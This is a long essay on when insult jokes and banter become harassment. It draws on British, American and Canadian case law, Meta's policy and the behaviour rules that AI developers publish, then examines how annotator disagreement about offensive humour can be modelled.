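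Farah's joke is about both bland English food and Colin's sales figures. A model that considered only social groups would classify it as punching up, because a Muslim woman is mocking English food. If the model considered only the organisation chart, it would classify the joke as punching down, because a manager is mocking a subordinate. Each label fits one part of the joke. The remark about seasoning is a mild stereotype, and Colin is unlikely to lose a job or a flat because of it. But Farah will judge him on his sales figures next month, and she has raised them in front of the whole team, so he may reasonably wonder whether the joke is a warning.

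Colin's reply is weak evidence that the joke was banter, because he and the nine colleagues who laughed all depend on Farah. If he had often teased her about her own figures and she had taken it well, that would be better evidence. If he had a permanent contract and another manager reviewed his work, the joke would be less threatening, though he might still dislike it.

Suppose Colin had written the joke about Farah's figures, and had added that she should try selling during Ramadan, when she would at least be hungry for it. He has less power at work, so by rank he is punching up. But the addition makes her religion part of a joke about her competence, in a company where customers already ask for someone else. If her colleagues laugh, she may find it harder to object than her rank suggests, because a manager who complains about a joke can look humourless or weak. Her power over Colin's contract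 doesn't protect her from that, but she could use it to punish him for a joke she would have forgiven from a friend, so a model should also watch what she does next.

The setting also matters. Kant and Norman cite a study in which people interpreted sexist jokes differently depending on whether the setting was a comedy club or a workplace. If Farah told the chicken joke about an unnamed colleague at an open-mic night, nobody there could connect it to Colin's contract.

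To judge the message, a model would need information about who can affect whose job, what the joke is about, who else can read it, and how the two people have joked before. The chat might show the last two, but probably not that Colin's contract ends next month. The model shouldn't infer anyone's religion or ethnicity from a name to fill the gap. Its output could describe the message as probably harmless between equals and risky from a manager, and prompt the user to specify which applies.

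If Farah asks a model to write the joke, it can more easily find out whether she manages Colin, because it can ask her. If she does, it can leave out his sales figures and keep the part about the chicken. It should still consider whether Colin has ever joked about his cooking or only Farah has.

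## Can the line be written down as rules?

Written rules already apply to Farah and Colin's jokes. Harassment law covers their office, their chat platform probably has its own policy, and if Farah asks an AI model for a joke, the company that made the model may have published instructions for it. The people who wrote these rules could not foresee every joke, so they used words such as "unwanted" and "reasonable", which somebody has to interpret each time.

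### Harassment law in Britain

Under section 26 of the UK's *Equality Act 2010*, harassment is unwanted conduct that is either sexual or related to age, disability, gender reassignment, race, religion or belief, sex, or sexual orientation. It must also have the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity or creating an "intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment" for them.

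Either purpose or effect is enough. Unwanted conduct can break the law if it was meant to humiliate a colleague, even if the target shrugged it off, or if it had that effect, even if it was only meant to be funny. To decide whether a joke had the effect, a tribunal must consider how the target perceived it, the other circumstances, and whether it is reasonable for the joke to have that effect. This last condition addresses Benatar's worry that hypersensitive people could veto everyone else's humour. "Unwanted" is an ordinary word, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in 2026 that it needs no further definition, as Solicitors Journal's *EAT clarifies role of consent in sexual harassment claims* reports.

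Many cruel jokes fall outside section 26. "Nobody would notice if you stopped turning up" has no obvious connection to a protected characteristic, although the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 may apply when someone keeps sending such messages. In Farah's joke about Colin, the remark about unseasoned English food might fall within section 26, because race includes national origins. The remark about his sales figures would not on its own, although it is more likely to frighten him.

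A complaint by David Evans, a sales representative with type 1 diabetes and close links to the Traveller community, tested the "banter" defence after his employer dismissed him in December 2016. He said colleagues had called him "salad dodger", "fat yoda" and, once, "fat ginger pikey" ("pikey" is a slur for Travellers). The employment tribunal found that the office was full of "jibing and teasing" and that Evans regularly called a friend "fat paddy". The man who used the slur was also a friend, and Evans saw him outside work before and after the remark. Only one colleague knew about Evans's links with Travellers, and Evans did not object at the time.

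The tribunal concluded that the comments were not unwanted, because Evans was such an active participant. It also found that nobody had meant to degrade him, that he had not taken offence, and that feeling degraded would have been unreasonable in that office. In *Mr D P Evans v Xactly Corporation Ltd* (2018), a judge of the Employment Appeal Tribunal refused to let his appeal go further. She accepted that the result might be surprising "at first blush" but held that the tribunal was entitled to reach it. Such appeals are about errors of law, so another tribunal might lawfully have decided the other way on the same evidence.

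The reasoning is weakest where it assumes that a man who joins in welcomes everything. Trading jokes about weight doesn't mean he has agreed to a slur about people he is close to. The friendship and his silence at the time are better evidence that he didn't mind the slur. The same judgment describes a colleague, Sarah, whom Evans hugged and called "pudding". She said she had asked him to stop and he had not, and managers had to take him aside. Sarah had objected to "pudding", even though it is a much gentler word than the slur.

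Emma Nunn's case depended on whether laughing along shows that a joke was welcome. She was the accounts manager of a family vehicle-recovery firm and complained, among other things, that a colleague had called her "eye candy". The tribunal found that she had joined in sexual banter and laughed at some of the remarks. Her lawyer argued that women may play along to fit in. In *Emma Nunn v G and MJ Crouch and Son Ltd* (2025), the appeal judge agreed that this can happen but decided that the tribunal had considered it. Nunn had complained about other remarks, which suggested that she could object when she was upset.

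This is close to asking whether a target could safely have objected, which is a better question than whether she laughed, but it can still give the wrong answer. One of Nunn's earlier complaints was about a man she did not work alongside, which may have been easier than complaining about someone at the next desk. The judge quoted an earlier ruling that urged tribunals not to put too much weight on a delay, because a victim may find it very hard to complain straight away.

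Employers who defend harassment claims by calling the conduct banter often lose. A tribunal found for Megan Bratt, a legal secretary in Lincoln, and explained that a joking remark can be harassment as well as an aggressive one, according to Legal Futures' *Not just banter*. In another case, four waitresses in their twenties and thirties had taken part in sexual banter with the 73-year-old who controlled their restaurant. The law firm Frettens' article *Sexual banter* cites it as authority that joining in does not prevent a finding of harassment. The insult need not be about the person who complains, and Machins' *Employment Tribunal Rules Workplace Banter Can Amount to Sexual Harassment* describes a Manchester case as a reminder that people can suffer harassment from conversations between other colleagues.

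Since 30 October 2026, British employers have also had to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent sexual harassment of their staff, rather than only "reasonable steps". The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action to tackle harassment at work* (2026) explains that staff are now also protected from harassment of any kind by customers and clients, such as a diner who intimidates a waiter. Under the *Employment Rights Act 2025*, an employer is responsible for harassment by an outsider if it failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it.

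Acas' *Sexual harassment*, guidance from Britain's workplace advisory service, gives the example of Jo, who is uncomfortable in a workplace with a culture of "banter". A co-owner comments on Jo's appearance and later tries to force Jo into a cupboard. The firm then trains staff in Jo's area but does nothing about the banter elsewhere, and Acas thinks this is very unlikely to be enough. Employers therefore have a reason to deal with office joking before anyone complains, including joking that a tribunal might later excuse.

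### Two supreme courts

American judges had to consider the same problem in a case from an offshore oil rig. Joseph Oncale said that some of the men in his all-male crew had sexually humiliated him and threatened to rape him. Lower courts held that he had no claim because he was also a man. In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed and sent the case back.

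Justice Scalia's opinion also said that judges can keep the law against sex discrimination from becoming a general code of manners by assessing how severe the conduct would seem to a reasonable person in the plaintiff's position, considering all the circumstances. A football coach who smacks a player on the bottom as he runs onto the field has not created an abusive workplace, but the coach's secretary might reasonably find the same gesture abusive in the office. Scalia thought that a description of the words and physical acts often leaves out what matters, including the relationships and expectations around them.

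The Canadian case was about Mike Ward, a comedian who performed a show between 2010 and 2013 that mocked well-known people from Quebec's artistic community. One of them was Jérémy Gabriel, a high school student with a disability who had a singing career. Ward made fun of his looks and joked about having tried to drown him. Gabriel's parents complained in 2012, and the Quebec Human Rights Tribunal found that Ward had discriminated against him. The Supreme Court of Canada overturned that decision by five votes to four on 29 October 2021, according to its *Case in Brief* (2021).

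Chief Justice Wagner and Justice Côté, writing for the majority, relied on the tribunal's finding that Ward had chosen Gabriel because he was famous. Quebec's human rights charter does not prohibit discrimination based on fame, so the tribunal had no authority over the case. They also held that a discrimination claim over speech requires a reasonable person to see the words as inciting others to detest or vilify the target's humanity, and as likely to lead to discriminatory treatment of him. In their view, Ward's jokes met neither requirement. They called mocking the looks of a disabled young person repugnant, but did not think that was enough.

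Justices Abella and Kasirer, dissenting in *Ward v. Quebec* (2021), saw the case as being about a disabled child's right to be free from public humiliation and bullying. In their view, Gabriel's fame may have drawn Ward's attention, but Ward mocked his disability, and Gabriel did not lose his protection by becoming famous. They also thought the jokes presented him as disposable. Schmitz (2021), in *Comic's ridicule of well-known child singer with a disability*, described the dissent as "palpably outraged".

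The dissent is more convincing on the first point. A comedian's reason for picking a target can differ from what he mocks, as when he picks a billionaire for his money and then jokes about his stammer. The majority's two requirements are harder to dismiss, because they limit the law to jokes that change how other people treat the target. But that change is difficult to prove, as the mixed evidence on Ford's theory shows, and the requirements give little weight to what the jokes did to Gabriel himself. The majority also did not decide that Ward's jokes were lawful in every respect, since the tribunal has no power to hear defamation claims.

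All three countries use a reasonable person test, but the tests differ. The British test is partly whether the target's reaction was reasonable. American judges imagine someone in the target's position, and the Canadian majority imagined someone considering how the words would affect other people. A developer who instructs a model to flag "whatever a reasonable person would call harassment" has therefore left out the most important part of the instruction, which is what that person should judge and from whose position.

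### Rules that wait for a report

A platform cannot hold a long hearing about each comment. In August 2026, Meta's *Bullying and harassment* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, instead sorted people into groups and listed what Meta removes for each. The policy protected everyone from calls for their suicide and from repeated unwanted contact. It gave private individuals more protection than public figures, who included national politicians and people with over a million followers, and gave the most to children who were not public figures.

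This deals with power fairly crudely. Followers are easy to count, but someone with a million of them can still be the least powerful person in their office. The policy is more exact about tragedy. Meta removes claims that a violent tragedy did not happen or that its victims are lying. A joke blaming Liverpool supporters for Hillsborough would not break that rule, because it denies neither the disaster nor the deaths. The policy also bans mocking someone's death or medical condition, but this protects adult public figures only when they are "purposefully exposed" to the mockery, as when someone tags them in a post. It is unclear how this works for a public figure who has died, though the policy evidently covers some dead people, since it makes an exception for anyone who died before 1900.

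Meta acts on several milder kinds of insult against private adults only if the person targeted reports them. These include swearing at someone, expressing contempt, and making negative claims about a person's character or abilities. Dan's joke about the chisel is arguably a negative claim about Priya's abilities, so Meta would leave it up unless Priya reported it. In its response to the case *Gender Identity Debate Videos*, Meta said it may require such reports to allow "banter among friends".

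Meta has no record of what Priya and Dan have agreed, so it treats the joke as welcome until she reports it. She can do that without saying anything in the group chat, where she would be under pressure to laugh, and the rule lets two people react differently to the same words. Some of what Meta removes after a report isn't insulting, including positive descriptions of someone's appearance and "non-negative" claims about their abilities. Meta could therefore act on "Lovely loaf again" if Priya reported it as coming from the former boyfriend she had blocked.

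But the absence of a report is weaker evidence that the target doesn't mind than the target saying so. The people a YouTuber films in a shopping mall may never learn that the video exists. Others know about a post but fear that the sender will guess who reported it, or want the teasing to stop without getting a friend into trouble. By the time anyone reports a humiliating post, a whole school may have read it. Meta partly allows for this by protecting private children from the first group of milder insults without requiring a report. For some content, it also accepts confirmation from an authorised representative, including on behalf of someone who has died, which could help a bereaved family but not a friend or distant cousin.

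Reports can also mislead in the other direction, because someone who is losing an argument can report fair criticism as an insult. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta says that bullying is harder to detect proactively because it is so personal, and that this is one reason it relies on reports. That is a reasonable way to run a platform, but it would be a mistake to train a model on the assumption that every unreported joke was harmless, because the model would learn which people tend to complain as well as which jokes hurt.

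### Instructions for AI models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a document about how its models should behave. The company called it a "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026). In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz described the February 2025 version as a five-level chain of command, which determines whose instructions take priority, plus specific rules for safety and performance.

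In that version, OpenAI instructs its models not to harass anyone or help users bully other people. If users ask for a roast of themselves, the model should generally provide one unless the content would be truly harmful. In one example, a user asks for a savage roast and lists some facts about his looks and hobbies. OpenAI labels a cheerful refusal as the wrong answer.

This rule is sensible in the easiest case, where the person asking is also the target and has chosen the subjects. A request to roast a friend for their fortieth birthday falls between the two instructions. The friend has not asked to be roasted, but the user is probably not a bully, so the model has to decide which instruction fits the request better.

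Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for them in January 2026. Users may ask Claude for crude language or harsh feedback. A business that builds a product on Claude may restrict Claude in many ways, but it may not have Claude demean users in ways they would not want. That rule would allow a roasting app whose users want insults, but not a shop's complaints service that mocks its customers. When others might be harmed, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh, among other things, how severe the harm would be, whether people consented and how vulnerable they are.

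The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a particular message and choosing the best response to all of them. Suppose a thousand people ask for jokes about a colleague's baldness for a leaving party. Most of them are probably planning a real party, so a few gentle jokes will do much more good than harm. If the request adds that the colleague "hates it when we bring this up", more of the senders are bullies, and even the well-meaning ones will upset the colleague. The model has to guess these proportions, and it still won't know whether a particular colleague will mind.

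### A trial rule

A short rule can combine the four criteria:

1. An insult is acceptable if its target has welcomed jokes on that subject and could have refused without risk. Nobody can agree for someone else.
2. If the speaker has power over the target, laughing along does not count as agreement. Nobody needs permission to mock what people do with public power.
3. If nobody has asked the target, an insult is acceptable only when their history with the speaker shows that both enjoy such jokes, and only in front of people who know that history.
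4. A joke about a real death, illness or disaster is unacceptable if people close to it are likely to hear it and have not welcomed it.

| Case | The joke | Answer | Missing facts or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' chat | Dan asks whether Priya's loaf comes with a chisel | Acceptable (3) | None, unless someone posts it elsewhere |
| RoastMe post | A stranger tells a man holding the forum's sign that his haircut looks like a court order | Acceptable (1) | Did friends push him into posting? If the joke is about his hospital wristband, does the sign cover illness? |
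| Manager and trainee | A manager tells the team that a trainee's spreadsheet needs a counsellor, and the trainee sends a laughing face | None yet | Does the trainee tease the manager too? Who decides whether the trainee stays? |
| Roast honoree's child | A speaker says the guest took a second job to get away from his twelve-year-old daughter | Unacceptable (1) | None: the guest cannot agree for her |
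| Politician | After a ferry sinks, a comedian says the minister who cut inspections has ordered a review into whether water is wet | Two opposite answers | Clause 2 allows it, but clause 4 forbids it if bereaved families will hear |
| Recently dead athlete | The day after a footballer known for diving dies in a car crash, a rival fan posts that he'll be up again in a minute | Unacceptable (4) | If a teammate says it at the wake, would the family welcome it? |

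Rewording clause 4 to protect only the people who suffered in a disaster, and not anyone responsible for it, would not fully solve the minister's case. Somebody would have to establish who was responsible, and the first answer can be wrong, as it was after Hillsborough. A comedian could also mock the minister by describing the drowned passengers in detail, which would satisfy the new wording and still hurt their families.

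Ranking the clauses would also remove the conflict. But if tragedy always outranked power, nobody could satirise a government's handling of a disaster while it still mattered. If power always outranked tragedy, any joke about the dead would be acceptable as long as it also mentioned a minister. Scoring each criterion and adding up the points would avoid a fixed order, but someone would still have to make the same judgments when choosing the weights.

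The rule is also too strict. It would forbid the joke about a stingy uncle at a birthday roast if nobody had asked the uncle and he didn't know the speaker, even though the joke would embarrass him for one evening at most. An exception for mild jokes would fix this, but people would disagree about which jokes are mild.

Missing facts are a different problem, because a rule can at least specify what to do without them. The right default depends on the model's task. If the model is writing the manager's joke, it can leave the trainee out, and the joke loses almost nothing. A model judging the message should not call it harassment on this evidence, but could suggest that someone ask the trainee privately.

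### Rules or judgment?

People who prefer rules to case-by-case judgment usually begin with fair notice, the principle that it is unfair to punish someone for a joke if they could not have found out beforehand that it was forbidden. The tribunal in Nunn's case sat for eleven days and produced 249 pages, about two and a half years after she brought her claim. That may have been a fair way to settle a past dispute, but her colleagues could not have read those pages before they spoke.

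Rules also make decisions more consistent. Meta has more than 15,000 reviewers, and if each followed their own sense of humour, one could remove a joke that another would leave up. Students in the study by Knegtmans and colleagues found offensive jokes more acceptable after recalling a time when they had power, so the position of the person judging a joke may affect the decision. And a published rule gives people something definite to criticise.

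The case for judgment is that jokes vary too much for strict rules to cover. A rule precise enough to apply without thinking, such as a list of banned words, would have caught the slur in Evans's office but missed "pudding". People can also learn to stay just within a precise rule. Anthropic generally favors good judgment over strict rules in its constitution because rules often don't cover unforeseen situations, but it accepts that rules are more predictable and harder to manipulate. For example, a user who wants a cruel joke has a reason to argue that their case is special, and a model that decides case by case has to consider that argument.

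Vaguer wording leaves the dispute unresolved, because people still have to judge what words like "reasonable" mean. British employers now have to take every reasonable step against sexual harassment, but they have no complete list of those steps. A UK government factsheet, *Preventing workplace sexual harassment enabling regulations about reasonable steps*, explains that later regulations may specify some, such as risk assessments and published policies. A written rule also gives people notice only if they hear about it. In a survey that Acas published before the duty took effect, 41% of employers were unaware of it.

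Firm rules work best where the deciding fact is easy to see and a mistake would be serious. "Stop when the target asks" and "do not insult a child to entertain a parent's guests" are two such rules, and they would prevent few good jokes. For the manager and the trainee, or the comedian and the ferry, a firm rule would produce too many wrong answers, so judgment is better even though it is less predictable. Judgment gives people less notice of what is allowed, but explaining decisions can make up for some of that. If a moderator removes Dan's joke and tells him that Priya didn't appear to be joining in, he can send the rest of the conversation, including what she said about his cake.

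## How far do people agree, and what does their disagreement teach a model?

If developers can't define what a reasonable person would object to, they can ask many people to judge many jokes and train a model on their answers. How well this works depends partly on how much those people agree.

HaHackathon, a 2021 competition for programs that rate humour and offence, provides some of the best evidence. Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (*SemEval-2021 Task 7*, 2021) collected 8,000 tweets and took 2,000 jokes from a public collection. They chose half of the jokes for mocking a group that hate speech often targets, and half for mentioning such a group without mocking it. About 20 Americans rated each tweet and joke, five from each of four age groups between 18 and 70.

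The annotators first said whether the text was a joke, judging by its form and not by whether they laughed. If it was, they rated how funny it was from 1 to 5 or chose "I don't get it". They also said whether it was generally offensive, meaning that it targeted people just for belonging to a group or would probably offend many people, and, separately, whether it offended them personally, including on someone else's behalf. If they answered yes to either, they rated the offence from 1 to 5.

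People mostly agreed about whether a text was a joke (0.736), agreed less about how offensive it was (0.518), and agreed very little about how funny it was (0.124), on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The figure for offence is probably too high, because the texts ranged from harmless tweets to jokes chosen as likely to offend. People would probably agree less about borderline jokes.

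### Men, women and age

A year later, *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analysed the answers of the 1,821 annotators by gender and age. Humour correlated at -0.13 with general offence and -0.19 with personal offence, so people found offensive jokes slightly less funny, but offence ratings predict very little about how funny a joke is. The two kinds of offence correlated at 0.60, so people often thought a joke would offend others without being offended themselves.

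Women's humour ratings fell with both general and personal offence, while men's fell with personal offence but had almost no relationship with general offence. The link between offence and lower humour ratings was stronger among older annotators. The oldest annotators, aged 56 to 70, were the most likely to give a joke the maximum score for general offence, and those aged 26 to 40 gave the highest humour ratings.

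Most of these differences are small. Meaney and colleagues compared men's and women's average ratings of the same texts. Men's average was higher in 53% of cases for humour, 47% for general offence and 41% for personal offence, where 50% would mean no difference. An annotator's gender therefore barely helps predict whether they will find a joke funny, and helps somewhat more to predict whether it will personally offend them.

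Men and women differed far more about a few jokes. In one, someone says they help blind kids and then explains that "blind" is a verb. Women rated it 2.2 for general offence and men rated it 0.17. But men were more offended than women by a pun about a Jewish pirate whose wife has died (2.1 against 1.0). The researchers picked these examples from the widest gaps among thousands of texts. With about 20 annotators per text, some wide gaps would appear by chance.

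The annotators also weren't told who was telling each joke or to whom, so their ratings can't show how consent, friendship or power would have changed their judgments.

### Predicting which jokes divide people

A model would be more useful if it could recognise jokes that people disagree about, because it could then ask for more information or pass them to a person. In the HaHackathon task, 36 teams tried to predict which jokes were controversial, which the organisers defined as having humour ratings that varied more than the median joke's.

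The winning system classified 49.4% of the jokes correctly, while a program that labelled no joke controversial would have got 54.6% right. The organisers ranked the teams by F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that belong in the category, and the winner scored 0.630. Five teams tied on 0.624, the score a program would get by labelling every joke controversial. The best system for recognising jokes had an F1 of 0.985.

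Newer systems have the same problem. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers label each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic as sexist or not. All three agreed on 65.9% of the comments. The researchers then tested whether models could pick out the rest, scoring each model by its chance of ranking a contested comment above a unanimous one. Guessing would score 0.5. A simple model that only counted words scored about 0.6, the best language model trained on the comments scored 0.672, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored between 0.536 and 0.620.

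A language model's uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to human disagreement, at least for these comments. The comments are not jokes, and a larger group of annotators would have disagreed about some of the comments on which all three agreed.

### Beliefs and group identity

A person's beliefs can predict their judgments better than their race does. For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and measured the raters' attitudes. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people, including a joke that white travellers needn't worry about catching AIDS in Africa. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they found these posts (a correlation of -0.57). People who considered hate speech harmful found them more racist (0.53). Black and white annotators differed much less, with average offensiveness ratings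 of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

In a second study, resembling an ordinary labelling project, six people rated each of 571 posts, and their beliefs were linked to their ratings in the same direction as in the first study. Sap and colleagues also found that more conservative annotators were more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A post's label can therefore depend on who happened to sign up to rate it. Annotators' sense of their own power may also affect their ratings, if the results of Knegtmans and colleagues hold up.

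In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected enough ratings to compare groups in more detail. They used 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In-house experts considered more than 40% of the conversations benign, and most of those were banter. After the researchers removed careless annotators, 104 Americans remained, each of whom had rated every conversation. Which ethnic group agreed most among themselves depended on the measure. It was Latine annotators on one measure and white annotators on two others.

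More recent work confirms that group identity matters but explains little of the disagreement. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026), demographic information improved predictions of safety ratings in all but two of the datasets, but it reduced the unexplained variation between annotators by only about 5% on average. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reanalysed the DICES ratings by gender, age, education and ethnicity, and cautions that such findings don't show what any individual will value. A 60-year-old woman, for example, belongs to several groups whose averages may differ.

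*Who and What?* (2026) found only two characteristics of annotators that predicted toxicity ratings in all three parts of the data: whether they were fine with seeing the particular post and whether they wanted it removed. These are of limited use, since wanting a post removed is nearly the same judgement as calling it toxic. A developer would also have to ask the same people about every new joke.

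### Why people disagree

Some disagreements disappear when annotators compare their answers. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, annotators at first gave identical answers for between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed the answers that differed. Once they had corrected mistakes and marked the answers that could both be right, the figure was at least 72% for every question. In most of the remaining cases, they still disagreed but accepted that the other interpretation was valid.

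Annotators disagree for different reasons, which need different remedies. In *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2023), a linguist examined 2,574 tweets after five annotators disagreed over whether each one was offensive. The linguist attributed 66% of the disagreements mainly to subjectivity (such as political loyalties or feelings about swearing), 20% to ambiguity (such as sarcasm) and 14% to missing information. Only 12 tweets seemed to involve carelessness. These are informed guesses because the linguist could not question the annotators, and about 40% of the tweets fitted more than one category.

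When people disagree because of their values, clearer instructions can make their labels more consistent. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) includes this among its remedies for subjectivity. An instruction such as "mocking a religion is acceptable, but mocking its followers is not" would settle many cases, but the labels would then reflect the developer's values more than the annotators'. That is reasonable for a platform that wants to enforce a single policy, while a developer who wants to know what people think should keep the conflicting labels.

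When annotators disagree because they lack context, they need more information, and adding annotators doesn't help. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which may be hate speech depending on who wrote it. If 11 annotators imagine a stranger and nine imagine a friend, their votes reflect what they assumed about the writer, and they might all agree if they knew who it was. Showing annotators the whole thread, as Ziems and colleagues did, reduces this problem.

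People may also not get the joke. In HaHackathon, "I don't get it" made up 5.8% of men's ratings of texts from the joke collection and 7.4% of women's. The difference may only mean that women are more willing to admit it. Meaney and colleagues cite research in which women who were shown incomprehensible jokes tended to say they didn't understand, while men asked questions that hinted at it. The competition counted these answers as a humour score of 0, which treats a pun that someone didn't understand as a pun that failed. It would be better to record these answers separately, or to explain the reference and ask again.

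An annotator can also miss a reference without noticing. Someone who has never heard of Hillsborough may mistake a joke about it for an ordinary insult between football fans and label it harmless. Annotators who know the subject would recognize the reference, and a short note about what happened there would let others recognize it too.

Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to deal with, because developers can check for it and replace careless annotators. The HaHackathon organisers discarded 301 of 2,364 batches because the annotator had recognised too few obvious jokes. But careful people are inconsistent too. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, cites a study in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks.

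Checks for careless annotators should use clear cases, or they will remove people who just hold unusual opinions. Bazaid and Zubiaga hid comments with obvious answers among the others, and all nine annotators labelled at least 95% of these hidden comments correctly. But one of the three Moroccan annotators called 33% of comments sexist, and another called 55% sexist. Both were evidently paying attention, so they probably disagreed about what counts as sexist.

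### When 11 of 20 people call a joke offensive

Suppose that at Alan's retirement party a friend jokes that Alan's hearing aid has a special setting for his wife, which is off. A developer asks 20 people whether the joke is offensive, and eleven say yes. Only one of the five who wear hearing aids says yes, compared with ten of the other 15.

A majority label records the joke as offensive, just as it would if all 20 people had said so. During training, the model gives a probability q that the joke is offensive and receives a penalty of -ln q. The penalty is smallest when q is 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a joke that nearly half of the people thought was fine. The label also depends on which people are asked. Many projects use only three annotators, and if the developer had picked three of these 20 at random, there would have been a 42% chance that most of them said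 the joke was not offensive.

A soft label keeps the proportions, 55% yes and 45% no. The penalty becomes -0.55 ln q - 0.45 ln(1 - q), which is smallest when q is 0.55. The model therefore learns that the joke divides people. But a platform that removes everything above 50% will still remove this joke, so a soft label helps only if the platform treats close cases differently, for example by asking the target. The 55% is a share of votes, not the probability that the joke hurt Alan.

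A third method predicts each annotator's answer separately. The model usually has a shared part that processes the text and a small extra part for each person. If it learns well, it will predict 11 yeses and nine noes for this joke and match each answer to the person who gave it. The developer can then see that most of the people with hearing aids didn't mind.

Jury learning builds on such predictions. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argue that a majority vote settles disagreements without anyone deciding whose opinion should count. In their system, the developer chooses the make-up of a jury. The program repeatedly draws annotators who fit that description, predicts how each would vote, and combines the results. If the developer gives six of 12 seats to people with hearing aids, the expected number of votes for "offensive" is 6 × 1/5 + 6 × 10/15, or 5.2. The most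 likely verdict is now "not offensive", although the annotators' opinions are the same as before.

| Method | What the model learns about the joke | What remains unknown or undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | It is offensive | That nine people disagreed |
| Soft label | 55% of people call it offensive | Who disagreed |
| Individual annotators | How each person answered | Whose answers should count |
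| Jury learning | How a chosen group would vote | Whether the developer chose the right group |

Suppose a model always predicts the majority's answer. Its makers could report 100% accuracy, but the model would match the answer of a person picked at random from the 20 only 55% of the time. No model that gives everyone the same answer can do better on this joke, because "not offensive" would match only 45%.

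This limit is less severe across a whole dataset, since many items are easy. For the Arabic comments, a model that perfectly predicted the majority label would match a randomly chosen annotator about 89% of the time. But this overall figure understates the problem, because moderators could judge nearly all of the easy comments without help.

A model that can predict different answers for different people can beat 55% accuracy on Alan's joke, but it can't reach 100% if people sometimes answer the same question differently. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p, two attempts at it will differ with probability 2p(1 - p). If that probability is 25%, as in the study that Xu and Jurgens cite, then p is about 85%, and even a perfect model of that person could be right only about 85% of the time.

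### How well the methods work

Training models on annotators' disagreement has brought only modest gains in practice. Bazaid and Zubiaga trained language models on majority labels, soft labels and individual labels, and all three versions predicted the majority's answer about equally well. Soft labels usually brought the models closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models had become less confident in general, without learning which comments annotators disagree about.

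Majority labels can also hide whether a model is too strict or too lenient. GPT-5.6 Terra and the best of the smaller trained models had fairly similar overall scores, but GPT-5.6 Terra was too strict, often flagging religious advice about modesty as sexist, while the trained models missed subtler sexism.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 "Learning with Disagreements" competition, which used data closer to banter. One dataset had short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, and annotators had labelled whether each reply was ironic. Always guessing the most common answer got 31.6% of individual annotators' labels wrong. The winning system got 28.9% wrong and was the only one to do significantly better than that simple guess. It did better on a dataset of sarcastic remarks, where its predictions missed each person's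 rating by 15.6% of the scale on average, compared with 23.9% for the simple guess.

The winning team found that examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped a lot, while demographic details such as age and gender made almost no difference. This fits the evidence that demographic groups explain little about individuals. But every annotator in the test had also appeared in the training data. The target of a joke usually hasn't labelled anything, so a developer would have only demographic details, which helped least.

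Models of individual annotators also work worst for people with minority views, whom they are supposed to include. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets. The methods made larger errors for annotators who tended to disagree with everyone else, and the study found no significant evidence that providing more ratings helped. Some of those annotators may have been careless and therefore unpredictable, but others probably held consistent minority views that the methods failed to learn.

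In jury learning, the choice of jury affects the decisions. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators gave non-white jurors 2.9 times the share they had in the original dataset, and the new juries changed 14% of the classifications. The study doesn't show that the new decisions were better, because there was no agreed answer to compare them with. But if the makeup of a jury is published, critics can dispute specific choices.

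### Bystanders and targets

The moral objection to all of these methods is that none of the 20 people is Alan, the target of the joke. They can say how the joke looks to them, but not whether it hurt him or whether he had agreed to it. Asking more people would give a more precise measure of bystanders' opinion, but wouldn't bring that opinion any closer to Alan's.

Asking bystanders to imagine the harm to others is an unreliable substitute for asking the people affected. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, annotators rated the harm to themselves lower than the harm to other people. The gap was smaller for women and for annotators who weren't white, perhaps because the harmful images more often showed people like them. Bystanders may overestimate the harm to others, or they may be right that others are more at risk.

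*ModelCitizens* (2025) compared how members of a targeted group and outsiders rated the toxicity of the same content. Outsiders gave lower ratings than members for content about Asian people, but higher ratings for content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A developer therefore can't correct for outsiders' ratings simply by making a model stricter, because that would move it closer to Asian annotators' ratings but further from Black annotators' ratings.

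A defender of voting can reply that the targets of jokes disagree too. One of the five people with hearing aids found Alan's joke offensive and four did not. Black Americans disagreed about the jokes at Kevin Hart's roast. When a joke is about a whole group, letting any one member forbid it would give each member the veto that Benatar warns about. Opinions have to be combined somehow, and a jury with many members of the group is a sensible way to do it.

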